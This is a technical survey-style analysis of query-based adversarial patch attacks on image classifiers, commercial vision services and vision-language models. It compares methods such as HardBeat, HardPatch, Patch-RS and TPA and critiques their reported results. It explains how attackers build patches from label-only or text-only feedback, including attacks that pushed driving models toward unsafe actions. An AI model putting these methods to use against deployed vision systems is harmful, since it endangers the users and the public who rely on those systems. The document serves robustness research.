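GRAPHITE and SparseEvo, which cut down an image of the target class, have the weakest results in the comparison. Attacking a single victim image only requires pixels that push that image over the decision boundary. The same pixels may not work on other victim images, which have different colours and shapes in the same places. The ordinary toaster picture in Brown and colleagues' control test probably did badly for the same reason.

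The comparison puts GRAPHITE and SparseEvo at a disadvantage because Tao and colleagues trimmed both methods' finished masks to 49 pixels to match HardBeat's patch. But the full masks did not do much better. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, GRAPHITE's full masks covered 170 pixels on average and passed 90% on only one pair, after 128,000 queries. SparseEvo's covered 95 pixels and did not pass 90% on any pair.

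Traffic signs are a partial exception. With full masks of about 75 pixels on MobileNet_v2, SparseEvo had 66 pairs above 20%, compared with 64 for HardBeat, although it had fewer above 50%. Unlike cats, which appear in many poses, signs of one kind look much the same from picture to picture, so a copied pixel usually falls on the same part of the sign.

The best location also differs between images. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared patches made for single images with a shared set, using models that describe pictures in words. In targeted attacks, the shared patches needed more queries and produced answers less similar to the attacker's text. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the models being sensitive to different regions in different images. A shared patch can only be put where it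 works well on average. HardBeat has the same restriction because it pastes its square at one fixed position on every image.

### More queries, more images or a larger patch

Tao and colleagues tested how the query budget affected the 11 CIFAR-10 pairs that passed 80% with ResNet18. About half passed 70% within 10,000 queries, while others needed most of the budget. The patch for frog to dog reached 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000. HopSkipJump also found a few good patches within 10,000 queries, but it was still failing on the harder pairs at 50,000. HardBeat did best on these 11 pairs, so the results give little evidence about whether a larger budget would make the attack succeed on the rest.

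With a fixed budget, using more images means fewer readings. The next table shows how this worked out on the same network.

| Images | Most readings possible | HardBeat above 90% / 50% | HopSkipJump above 90% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 2 / 12 | 1 / 6 |
| 30 | 1,667 | 4 / 19 | 2 / 9 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3 / 22 | 2 / 9 |
| 100 | 500 | 7 / 25 | 0 / 7 |

HardBeat did better with a wider variety of images, even though it got fewer readings. HopSkipJump did not improve with more than 30 images, which fits the cancelling problem, because more images add more conflicting directions. Some of the counts are so small that repeating the test could change their order.

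Patch size matters more than shape. A 3-by-3-pixel square, covering 0.9% of the image, passed 50% on five pairs and 90% on none. A 5-by-5 square (2.4%) passed 50% on 13 pairs, and a 7-by-7 square on 25. Other shapes with nearly the same area as the 7-by-7 square gave similar results. A 3-by-16 rectangle passed 50% on 25 pairs, a 5-by-10 rectangle on 20, and two separate 5-by-5 squares on 24.

These results may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The 7-by-7 patch has 147 colour values to adjust, while a patch covering the same share of a 224-by-224 image would measure 49 by 49 pixels and have 7,203 values. Random changes reveal less about each value when there are more of them, so the attack would probably be less effective with the same number of queries, unless the attacker coloured the patch in larger blocks.

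### Tests on Azure and Clarifai

Tao and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded the SVHN house-number images and had each service train a model. The Azure model recognised 94.8% of digits correctly, and the Clarifai model 89.0%. They gave each attack only ten images and 240 queries per patch, enough for 24 readings, and tested the finished patches on 100 images.

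| Service | HardBeat, average success | HardBeat, range over ten pairs | HopSkipJump, average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 74% | 57% to 90% | 60% |
| Clarifai | 74% | 54% to 93% | 53% |

All 20 of HardBeat's patches passed 50%. On the SVHN models that Tao and colleagues ran themselves, only about a third of the pairs did, with 50,000 queries and 100 images. The pairs chosen for the online test were probably easy, since all ten on Clarifai had 3 or 4 as the target digit and HopSkipJump also did far better online than on the local models. So the 74% is good evidence that a few hundred queries can be enough for some pairs, but it isn't an estimate for a randomly chosen pair.

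The researchers had trained these models themselves and, according to Tao and colleagues' conference slides, never put them into use. The test therefore shows that the attack works through a commercial interface, but it doesn't show that the attack would defeat a company's own classifier. In a similar earlier test on Azure, Wu and colleagues' whole-image pattern fooled a tutorial model for handwritten digits 83.1% of the time in untargeted attacks and 40.5% in targeted ones.

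Azure may not have been a label-only service either. Microsoft's *Custom Vision Prediction 3.0* shows that Custom Vision, Azure's tool for training image classifiers, returns a probability with each label. If Tao and colleagues used this tool, they must have ignored the probabilities, which a real attacker could have used.

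## Vision-language models that return only text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Someone who queries it usually sees the answer but no confidence scores or gradients. Ai and colleagues therefore call HardPatch, their patch attack on these models, a "hard-label" attack. However, an attacker can learn more from a sentence than from a class label, and HardPatch relies on this extra information.

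### Turning an answer into a number

The attacker compares the model's answer with the sentence the attacker wants it to give. A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical sentences and lower for unrelated ones. The attacker runs the encoder, so computing the similarity takes no additional queries to the vision-language model.

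In this invented example, the attacker wants the answer "a speed limit sign" for a picture of a stop sign:

| Image | Classifier's label | Vision-language model's answer | Similarity to the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | stop sign | a red stop sign on a corner | 0.50 |
| Patch A | stop sign | a red sign on a corner | 0.55 |
| Patch B | stop sign | a round sign with a number | 0.75 |

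The classifier's labels give no reason to prefer either patch, while the sentences show that patch B is closer to working.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses this similarity to adjust faint noise across the whole image. The attack first makes the noise on public models, then improves it by querying the victim model. In each of eight steps, it tries 100 random changes and weights each one by how much it raises the similarity. The queries raised the average similarity from 0.48 to 0.79 on one model and from 0.40 to 0.54 on LLaVA. For unaltered images, the answers had an average similarity of 0.39 to 0.46 to randomly chosen target sentences, so a score of about 0.45 means that the attack has achieved nothing.

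### How HardPatch chooses and fills cells

HardPatch divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. It blacks out one cell at a time, asks the same question again, and measures how far the answer has moved:

sensitivity = 1 − similarity(new answer, original answer)

This takes 49 queries, after which HardPatch ranks the cells from most to least sensitive. It can miss cells that matter only in combination, but Ai and colleagues thought testing combinations would take too many queries.

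HardPatch then fills the most sensitive cell with random noise and improves the noise over 100 steps. In each step, it tries 200 small random changes, Δ₁ to Δ₂₀₀, and averages those that help:

new noise = old noise + average of φ_k·Δ_k, scaled to length 1

In a targeted attack, φ_k is 1 if change k raises the similarity to the wanted answer, and 0 otherwise. In an untargeted attack, φ_k is 1 if the change lowers the similarity to the original answer. HardPatch stops once the similarity to the wanted answer exceeds 0.8, or the similarity to the original falls below 0.6. Otherwise it moves on to the next cell, up to four cells, or 8.2% of the picture.

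HardPatch's formula resembles HardBeat's direction estimate, but it ignores failed changes instead of moving away from them. This may be a flaw, because the random colour changes don't average to zero. Ai and colleagues compute each change as u·e^(u−1), where u is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so the average is about 0.14. Unless they centre the changes first, each step mostly brightens the whole cell, regardless of the model's output. HardBeat avoids this problem by subtracting the average reply.

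HardPatch also limits most of its noise to 16 of the 255 colour levels, whereas the other patch attacks can change a pixel by any amount. It is unclear whether the limit applies to the noise itself or to its difference from the original cell.

### Results on models from 2023

Ai and colleagues ran their main tests on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, using photographs from MS-COCO and ImageNet and a set of computer-generated pictures. The models had to classify the pictures, caption them or answer questions about them, and the attacker usually tried to make them answer "Unknown". All four models were released in 2023. By December 2026, the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

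Across all these tests, targeted attacks raised the average similarity to the wanted answer from 0.37–0.52 to 0.80–0.88. Untargeted attacks lowered the average similarity to the original answer from 1 to 0.49–0.60. The results lie close to 0.8 and 0.6 because HardPatch stops at those values, so they don't show how far it could have changed the answers.

The number of cells has a clearer effect. These are averages over the four models and three tasks on MS-COCO:

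| Most cells changed | Share of the picture | Similarity to "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 0.85 |

With four cells in random order, the average was 0.70, lower than with two ranked cells. Ranking therefore helps HardPatch a lot, although it barely helped GRAPHITE.

The noise also matters, so HardPatch does more than hide part of the picture. When Ai and colleagues blacked out the cells without adding noise, the answers stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. By contrast, plain rectangles were enough for nearly all untargeted attacks on classifiers, though they covered more of the image.

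Ai and colleagues also tried noise over the whole picture. With the same colour limit, it needed about twice as many steps and still did worse. It matched HardPatch only when they raised the limit to 64 colour levels, which made the noise easy to see.

The comparison with other published attacks is less reliable. Ai and colleagues say they halved HardPatch's colour limit to 8 levels for this comparison, but all six of its scores match the averages from the main tests to three decimal places. Such a change is very unlikely to leave every score the same, so the comparison probably reuses the main results.

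On somewhat newer models, the average similarity was 0.814 for Qwen2-VL, 0.798 for Intern-VL, 0.772 for Claude 3.5 and 0.759 for GPT-4V. The last three averages are below HardPatch's threshold for success, 0.8, so at least some attacks on those models failed.

Altered images can fool more recent models too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0. But the attacker creates the noise using other models that they can inspect, so these results don't show that an attacker could find a working patch from text answers alone.

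Ai and colleagues also tested simple defences. Randomly rotating the picture lowered the average similarity on MS-COCO from 0.85 to 0.79. On ImageNet, smoothing, JPEG compression, colour distortion and a method called patch diffusion lowered it from about 0.84 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Every defence therefore pushed the average below the 0.8 that HardPatch requires for success. Ai and colleagues still conclude that HardPatch is robust, and the answers did stay far from normal.

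### Similarity is a poor substitute for a success rate

Ai and colleagues give success rates in only one comparison. HardPatch succeeded 81% of the time with 150 queries, whole-image noise 69% with 300, and white-box attacks 91% to 93% with 10 or 20. They don't say which model they attacked or what counted as success. Elsewhere they define targeted success as an exact match with the wanted answer, which is much stricter than a similarity of 0.8.

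An earlier attack shows how loosely the two measures are related. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box*, made a universal patch meant to work on any picture and any question, also using only text answers. They measured both similarity and success on MS-COCO with Flamingo, another vision-language model:

| Task | Similarity to the wanted answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.862 | 73% |
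| Captioning | 0.803 | 51% |
| Answering questions | 0.839 | 84% |

A similarity just above 0.8 can therefore mean that only half of the attacks worked.

Exact-match rates can also be misleading. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Chen and Hu (2026) mostly tried to make models answer "I don't know". They report exact matches with that answer in 84.5% to 90.1% of attacks on image files and 71.5% to 75.7% of attacks with printed patches. With other wanted answers, the rates fell as low as 77.8% on image files and 69.9% with printed patches. Identical sentences have a similarity of 1, so if 90.1% of the answers had matched exactly, the average similarity should have been above 0.9, but it was 0.869. Their "exact match" must therefore include some answers that were not identical to the wanted one.

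*Pandora's Box* also casts doubt on Ai and colleagues' claim that HardPatch is the first hard-label attack on vision-language models. The two papers share two authors. They also list the same 18 similarity scores, to three decimals, for unaltered images across three models and two image sets, although the HardPatch paper names CLIP as the encoder and *Pandora's Box* names Sentence-BERT. Different encoders are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so at least one paper probably names the wrong encoder or reuses the other's numbers.

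*Pandora's Box* weights directions as HardBeat does, with the same constants. On MS-COCO, this weighting raised the average similarity from about 0.70 to 0.83. HardPatch's universal variant instead averages each cell's sensitivity over the whole test set and fills the same cells in every picture. Because the researchers chose the cells using the test pictures, the results don't show whether the patches work on new pictures.

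### Query counts that do not add up

Ai and colleagues report that HardPatch typically takes 100 to 300 queries, but their settings imply far more. Ranking the cells takes 49 queries, and each step of noise adjustment takes another 200. The 150 queries in their comparison are too few for one step, and 100 steps on one cell would take 20,000.

The running times don't establish how many queries an attack needs. One estimate is 3 to 10 seconds per attack and another is 2.4 minutes. At the reported 0.1 seconds per query, 2.4 minutes allows about 1,400 queries, so a few hundred may not be enough.

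Other attacks with the same access have much larger query budgets. *Pandora's Box* allows 70,000 queries for a universal patch, and Liu, Chen and Hu allow 10,000.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, report using about 6,000 queries per patch to attack driving models in a simulator. They placed the patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard, and the models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The query count may be too low, because they describe averaging over five altered views of each candidate. If every view took a query, the total would be about 30,000.

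### Does "hard-label" fit?

The name fits if it refers to what the model returns, because HardPatch receives no confidence scores. The similarity it computes doesn't measure the model's confidence. If two patches produce the same sentence, the attacker can't tell which one brought the model closer to a different answer. A model's wording may also be partly random, so the similarity can rise by chance, and HardPatch would count that as progress.

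But the name HardPatch is misleading about how the attack searches. The attack only checks whether a change moved the model's answer closer to the wanted one. Some changes can pass this check and others fail it long before the attack succeeds, when an attacker targeting a classifier would see only failures.

*B-AVIBench* (2024) comes closer to a label-only attack on these models. In it, Zhang, Shao and colleagues adapted three whole-image methods (the Boundary Attack, PAR and SurFree). They count an attack as successful only if the model's score on the task falls to zero, and the search uses only whether each attempt succeeded. The search starts from noise that already causes a wrong answer, as PAR does on classifiers.

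The attacks differ in how much they take from each answer:

| Attack | What it records from an answer | Query budget or reported count |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the task score is zero | Up to 1,500 |
| *Pandora's Box* | Whether similarity to the wanted answer exceeds 0.55 | 70,000 |
| Liu, Chen and Hu | Whether similarity to the wanted answer exceeds 0.55 | 10,000 |
| HardPatch | Whether similarity improved | 100 to 300 |
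| Zhao and colleagues | How much similarity changed | About 800 |
| Fernandez and colleagues | The similarity itself | About 6,000 |

A similarity threshold of 0.55 gives a yes or no, but unaltered pictures already score about 0.45, so the attacker starts to see successes well before the model gives the wanted answer. Zhao and colleagues and Fernandez and colleagues use the similarity much as a score-based attacker uses confidence. Both call their attacks "black-box", not "hard-label", though "text-only" would describe the access more clearly.

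These query counts can't be compared with those for classifiers, because an attacker can learn from the model's sentence how close a failed patch came. The attacks also have different goals. DevoPatch minimises patch area, while HardPatch tries to pass a similarity threshold with at most four cells.

### Starting from a picture that gives the wanted answer

For a vision-language model, the equivalent of a target-class image is a picture for which the model already gives the wanted answer, or an answer close enough in meaning. An attacker who wants the answer "a photo of a cat" could paste a cat picture over the victim image, then shrink the cat picture while the similarity between the model's answer and the wanted one stays above 0.8. Starting from the cat picture would guarantee a first success, as starting from a target-class image does for DevoPatch.

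Starting the patch from a picture of the target object would probably work less well on a vision-language model than on a classifier. A classifier has to choose one label, but a vision-language model can answer "a cat next to a stop sign", so the patch might have to cover most of the stop sign to remove it from the answer. That longer answer would also be correct, which would strengthen the objection that the model is simply recognising the pasted object. For a target answer such as "Unknown", it is less obvious which picture to start from, though a blank or badly blurred one might work.

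Liu, Chen and Hu started patches from a picture of a cat, a picture of a dog or random noise, and got similarities of 0.886, 0.890 and 0.898, respectively. The wanted answer was "I don't know", which has nothing to do with cats or dogs, so this comparison doesn't show whether starting from a picture of the wanted answer helps. They also made models answer "A photo of a cat", apparently with patches that started from their standard dog picture, but they report no comparison with patches that started from a cat picture.

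Zhao and colleagues generated pictures of the wanted content from the target sentence. They then adjusted faint noise on the victim image until a public model represented the noisy image and the generated picture similarly, rather than pasting the picture in. None of these attacks copies part of a target picture and then shrinks it, so it remains unknown how small such a patch could be.

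## What is lost when scores are withheld

A label-only attacker cannot tell which of two failed patches came closer to succeeding. The direct way to measure this loss is to run the same attack twice, once with the model's confidence scores and once with only the top label. Jiang and colleagues did this for BSCA, an earlier patch attack on video, when they tested STDE.

BSCA covers parts of a clip with "bullet-screen comments", viewers' text that scrolls across the picture on some video sites. It places them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. BSCA can't carry out targeted attacks, so the comparison covers only untargeted ones, with at most 10,000 queries per clip.

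| Collection | Network | Success with scores | Success with labels | Queries with scores | Queries with labels | Area with scores | Area with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 70.9% | 59.4% | 4,222 | 4,821 | 6.93% | 6.31% |
| UCF-101 | NL | 78.2% | 68.3% | 3,405 | 5,059 | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 82.1% | 65.3% | 3,151 | 5,724 | 4.26% | 3.91% |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 90.3% | 81.1% | 2,217 | 3,003 | 4.49% | 4.20% |
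| Kinetics-400 | NL | 73.7% | 60.7% | 4,252 | 6,820 | 3.82% | 3.48% |
| Kinetics-400 | TPN | 64.9% | 67.6% | 5,966 | 5,597 | 7.19% | 7.21% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 67.1% | 3,869 | 5,171 | 5.06% | 4.75% |

Without scores, the success rate fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in five cases and rose by 3 points in the sixth. The average success rate fell by about 10 points, and the average query count rose by 1,300, or a third. Most of that rise may come from the extra failures. If every failed attack used all 10,000 queries, 10 more failures per 100 clips would add about 960 queries to the average.

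In the five cases where success fell without scores, the patches made with scores also covered 7% to 10% more area, which may account for part of their advantage. In the sixth case, the areas were almost equal and the attack did no worse without scores.

The Kinetics-400 results are less reliable than those for UCF-101. Jiang and colleagues say they attacked one clip from each of the 400 classes, so every success rate should be a multiple of 0.25%, but none of the six reported rates is. The score-based rates for NL and TPN would fit 42 and 37 successes in 57 clips. The label-only rates don't fit 57 clips, so the two versions of the attack may have been tested on different clips. On UCF-101, where most of the rates do fit the stated 101 clips, the average drop in success rate was 13 points.

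A search designed for labels can recover some of the lost success rate. Jiang and colleagues used STDE's evolutionary search to place plain white comments on the UCF-101 clips. Without scores, this attack fooled C3D on 65.3% of clips, about halfway between BSCA's two results. That is only six more clips than label-only BSCA, so the gain is tentative. The reported average of 1,229 queries can't be compared with BSCA's count, because the failed attacks alone would have pushed the average above 3,400 if each had used the full budget.

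### Five image attacks run without scores

Chen and colleagues gave five score-based image attacks only the predicted label and compared them with DevoPatch:

- HPA places rectangles of a single colour by random sampling.
- MPA also uses single-colour rectangles but chooses their position and size by reinforcement learning.
- TPA, from the same paper as MPA, fills square patches with textures typical of the target class.
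- AdvW overlays a logo, like a watermark, and searches for its best position and transparency.
- Patch-RS starts with a square of random colours, then makes random changes to its colours and position.

The next table gives their success rates on the same 1,000 images that Chen and colleagues used for DevoPatch. AdvW has no targeted results.

| Attack | Untargeted, ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Mixer-B | Targeted, ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Mixer-B |
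|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 98.8% | 98.1% | 87.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MPA | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| TPA | 84.8% | 82.3% | 96.1% | 82.0% | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| AdvW | 44.7% | 30.6% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 42.1% | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In untargeted attacks, all five methods still worked on a substantial share of the images. In targeted attacks, only TPA did.

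Chen and colleagues did not run the five attacks with scores, so the only score-based results for comparison come from other papers. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced Patch-RS and tested it against TPA. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) introduced MPA and TPA and tested them against HPA. All three papers allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones, but they used different networks, images and patch sizes.

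These are the untargeted results:

| Attack | Tested by | Feedback | Network | Patch area | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | Croce and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 2,808 |
| Patch-RS | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 10.05% | 55.4% | 4,754 |
| TPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 3.1% | 99.6% | 983 |
| TPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 10.05% | 84.8% | 2,768 |
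| MPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 100% | 9,681 |
| MPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 14.1% | 99.5% | 10,000 |
| HPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 99.5% | 10,000 |
| HPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 28.5% | 98.8% | 10,000 |

Yang and colleagues report the network's accuracy after the attack, and the success rates in the table are calculated from those figures. For TPA, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 0.3%, so the attack changed about 99.6% of the correct answers.

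Without scores, MPA and HPA, whose patch sizes can vary, still succeeded almost every time, but HPA's patches were 1.6 times as large as in the score-based test and MPA's were 2.6 times as large. Patch-RS and TPA had fixed patch sizes in Chen and colleagues' test, so their success rates fell instead, even though their patches were much larger than in the original tests.

The targeted results differ far more:

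| Attack | Tested by | Feedback | Network | Patch area | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | Croce and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 55.6% | 30,290 |
| Patch-RS | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 24.1% | 0.1% | 49,950 |
| TPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 99.7% | 8,643 |
| TPA | Croce and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 31,690 |
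| TPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 24.1% | 82.0% | 12,614 |
| MPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 25.9% | 28,361 |
| MPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 1.8% | 50,000 |
| HPA | Yang and colleagues | Scores | ResNet-50 | 71.5% | 23.2% | 50,000 |
| HPA | Chen and colleagues | Labels | ResNet-152 | – | 0% | 50,000 |

With scores, Patch-RS succeeded on more than half of the images using a square of 40 by 40 pixels. Without scores, it succeeded on one image in a thousand using a square of 110 by 110, more than seven times the area. Losing the scores seems to be decisive for this attack. A larger patch should make the attack easier, and the change of network is very unlikely to explain so large a drop, because ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50.

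The three TPA results show why figures from different papers can't be used to measure exactly how much is lost without scores. TPA did far better with labels in Chen and colleagues' test (82.0%) than with scores in Croce and colleagues' (6.0%), because the patch covered 24.1% of the image instead of 3.2%. Yang and colleagues' 99.7% also comes from a more generous test, in which TPA could add up to ten patches to an image, each covering 4% of it. The patch areas in the other two tests correspond to a single square.

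### Turning a label into a score

An attack written for scores needs a number for every class. Chen and colleagues made up these numbers from the label by label smoothing, a technique that normally serves to train networks. It gives the returned class a fixed high score and every other class the same low score. In the standard formula, with K classes and a smoothing factor ε,

score of the returned class = 1 − ε + ε/K

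score of every other class = ε/K

Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the returned class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001.

For targeted attacks, Patch-RS tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the target label's score. The next table shows this loss for the earlier stop-sign example, with an invented third patch that succeeds and a classifier with 1,000 labels.

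| Image | Real score for "speed limit 30" | Loss from real scores | Score made from the label | Loss from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 5% | 3.00 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Patch B | 40% | 0.92 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Patch C | 60% | 0.51 | 0.9001 | 0.11 |

With the real scores, the search moves from A to B to C. The converted scores are the same for A and B, so the loss changes only when the label does. Untargeted attacks have the same problem. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes score-based attacks as reducing a margin between two classes until it reaches zero. After the conversion, the margin stays at 0.9 until the attack succeeds.

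The choice of ε hardly affects a method like Patch-RS, which only checks whether one loss is lower than another. Changing ε changes the two possible loss values but not their order.

Chen and colleagues use label smoothing to convert the predicted label into scores. They describe this as inspired by Ilyas and colleagues and point out that it takes no extra queries. But Ilyas and colleagues made extra queries with noisy copies of each image to get a number that can rise gradually. Label smoothing needs none because it adds no information. It lets an attack designed for scores run, but the smoothed scores still show only whether each patch succeeded.

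### Why random search stalls

At each step, Patch-RS either changes a small square of colours inside the patch or moves the patch a short distance, and it keeps the change only if the loss goes down. Other score-based searches follow a similar rule. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, describes search-based attacks that keep a step if it lowers the score of the correct class.

When only the predicted label is available, the loss has two possible values and can't go down until a patch succeeds. Patch-RS therefore rejects every failed change and returns to its first random patch, so after 10,000 failures it is still testing small variations on that patch. It discards even a change that brought the image much closer to the target class, so improvements never accumulate.

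The design of Patch-RS makes this worse over time. Croce and colleagues designed it to make smaller changes as the search goes on, from large squares to small ones and finally to single colour values. Small changes make sense late in a search guided by scores, because the patch is probably close to a good solution by then. When scores are withheld, Patch-RS still makes finer and finer adjustments, but the patch may be far from a good solution.

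The query counts support this explanation. Chen and colleagues' average for Patch-RS appears to count each failure at the full budget, so the remaining queries must belong to the successes. On ResNet-152, the targeted attacks used about 49,950,300 queries on 1,000 images. The 999 failures account for 49,950,000 of these, so the single success took about 300. The same calculation for untargeted attacks gives about 530 queries per success. Patch-RS therefore either succeeded early, probably by luck, or used thousands of queries without succeeding.

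Targeted attacks that used scores took many more queries to succeed. Croce and colleagues also count each failed attack as using the full query budget, and their figures imply about 14,500 queries per success on ResNet-50. With that many queries, the attacks could make many small improvements, which they recognised from the scores.

Patch-RS normally starts a targeted attack far from the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label rarely changes there. An untargeted attack is more likely to succeed, because the patch can hide part of the victim object and any wrong label counts as success.

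### Why a texture rescues the attack

TPA starts with textures that resemble the target class. To make them, Yang and colleagues ran ImageNet training pictures through the VGG19 network and kept the parts that mattered most for the label. They recorded which visual features tended to occur together, sorted these records into 30 groups per class, and generated one texture from each group. This gave them a dictionary of 30,000 textures for the 1,000 classes.

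For each patch, TPA chooses five numbers instead of finding the colours one by one. One number sets the texture, two set the part of it to copy, and two set the position in the victim image. A random choice of these numbers has a reasonable chance of producing the target label, so TPA can soon distinguish good choices from bad ones, even with yes-or-no replies.

The reward is based on the logarithm of the target's score. With Chen and colleagues' conversion, it would be −9.21 for a failure and −0.11 for a success. During training, Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline, typically a recent average, from each reward. If every patch fails, the rewards all equal the average and the program learns nothing. If one patch in ten succeeds, its reward is well above the average. MPA learns in the same way, but its single-colour patches almost never produce the target label, so it usually has no success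 to learn from.

The same pattern appears in other tasks. For face verification, Chen and colleagues replaced the dictionary with photographs of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, and for video, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a video of the target class. The table gives the lowest and highest targeted success rates across the networks in each test, all for attacks without access to scores.

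| Task | Patch-RS | TPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1% to 0.5% | 71.8% to 91.0% |
| Faces from LFW | 1.0% to 6.0% | 52.5% to 76.0% |
| Faces from CelebA | 8.3% to 38.8% | 58.5% to 71.5% |
| Video clips | 1.0% to 6.9% | 51.6% to 82.6% |

Patch-RS did best on the CelebA faces, which are easier to attack than ImageNet classes. MPA's plain rectangles also succeeded there in 31.5% to 59.5% of attempts, compared with about 2% on ImageNet. Scores therefore seem to matter most when a random patch has almost no chance of success. An attacker with a good starting picture or an easier goal can succeed with only labels.

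TPA's dictionary requires the attacker to have a large set of labelled pictures for the relevant classes, which the query count doesn't reflect. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers can't normally obtain a model's training data. But the results for faces and video show that one suitable photograph or video can replace the dictionary, and DevoPatch needs no more than that.

### Universal patches

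Tao and colleagues also tested three score-based attacks, Bandits, SPSA and Sparse-RS, with only labels when they tested HardBeat. Bandits and SPSA add a random pattern to the image, subtract the same pattern from the original image, and compare the two scores to choose which way to move. With only labels, this comparison shows no difference unless the pattern changes the label of one of the two versions. Sparse-RS is the more general method behind Patch-RS.

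The next table shows how many of 90 class pairs passed success rates of 90% and 50% with ResNet18. It includes HopSkipJump, an attack designed to use only labels, for comparison.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, above 90% / 50% | SVHN, above 90% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| SPSA | 1 / 5 | 1 / 6 |
| Sparse-RS | 3 / 9 | 0 / 4 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 / 7 | 0 / 9 |
| HardBeat | 7 / 25 | 4 / 34 |

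Tao and colleagues attribute the poor results of the first three attacks to the missing scores. That is plausible, but they never ran these attacks with scores, so the test can't confirm it. The weak results could also come from the small patch, the limited number of queries, or the difficulty of making one patch work on many images. HopSkipJump did about as badly even though it needs no scores.

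Without scores, Sparse-RS stalls less than Patch-RS does on a single image because its loss is averaged over many images. Each additional image that gets the target label lowers the loss a little, so the attack can keep the change and build on it.

Results from Patch-RS give a rough idea of what an attack can achieve with scores. Croce and colleagues used it to make universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels for VGG, covering 5.0% of an ImageNet picture. The patches made VGG predict the target label on 70.8% of new images, averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes. HardBeat's patches cover almost the same share of the picture (4.79%), but on CIFAR-10 only 25 of 90 had a success rate above 50%. The task was also harder for the Patch-RS patches, which had to work at random positions and on images of any other class.

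However, Croce and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per patch, twice HardBeat's budget, and drew a new batch of 30 images every 10,000 queries. Their patches also had 7,500 colour values to adjust, while HardBeat's had 147. The gap suggests that scores help a great deal with universal patches, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is due to scores.

### Were the comparisons fair?

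The tests of image attacks probably exaggerate how badly score-based methods do when they get only labels. Chen and colleagues replaced the scores with labels but don't report adapting the searches to them. Patch-RS could have accepted changes that left the loss the same, so that the patch would drift to new patterns. It could also have restarted with a new random patch after a few hundred failures, since nearly all its successes seem to have come early. Neither adjustment takes extra queries. They probably wouldn't make targeted attacks succeed, but they might raise the untargeted success rate.

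TPA has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues' version stops when the reward has hardly changed for three rounds. With scores, a steady reward is a sign that the search has finished. But when the attacker sees only labels, the reward is constant as long as every patch fails, so the same rule could end an attack before its first success. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept the rule.

The limits on patch area also favour DevoPatch. Chen and colleagues gave TPA, AdvW and Patch-RS a fixed area for each network, always equal to that of a square slightly larger than DevoPatch's average patch. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, the fixed area was 10.05% of the image, compared with DevoPatch's average of 10.00%. But DevoPatch could vary its area between images, for example using 3% of one and 30% of another, while Patch-RS was limited to 10.05% of each.

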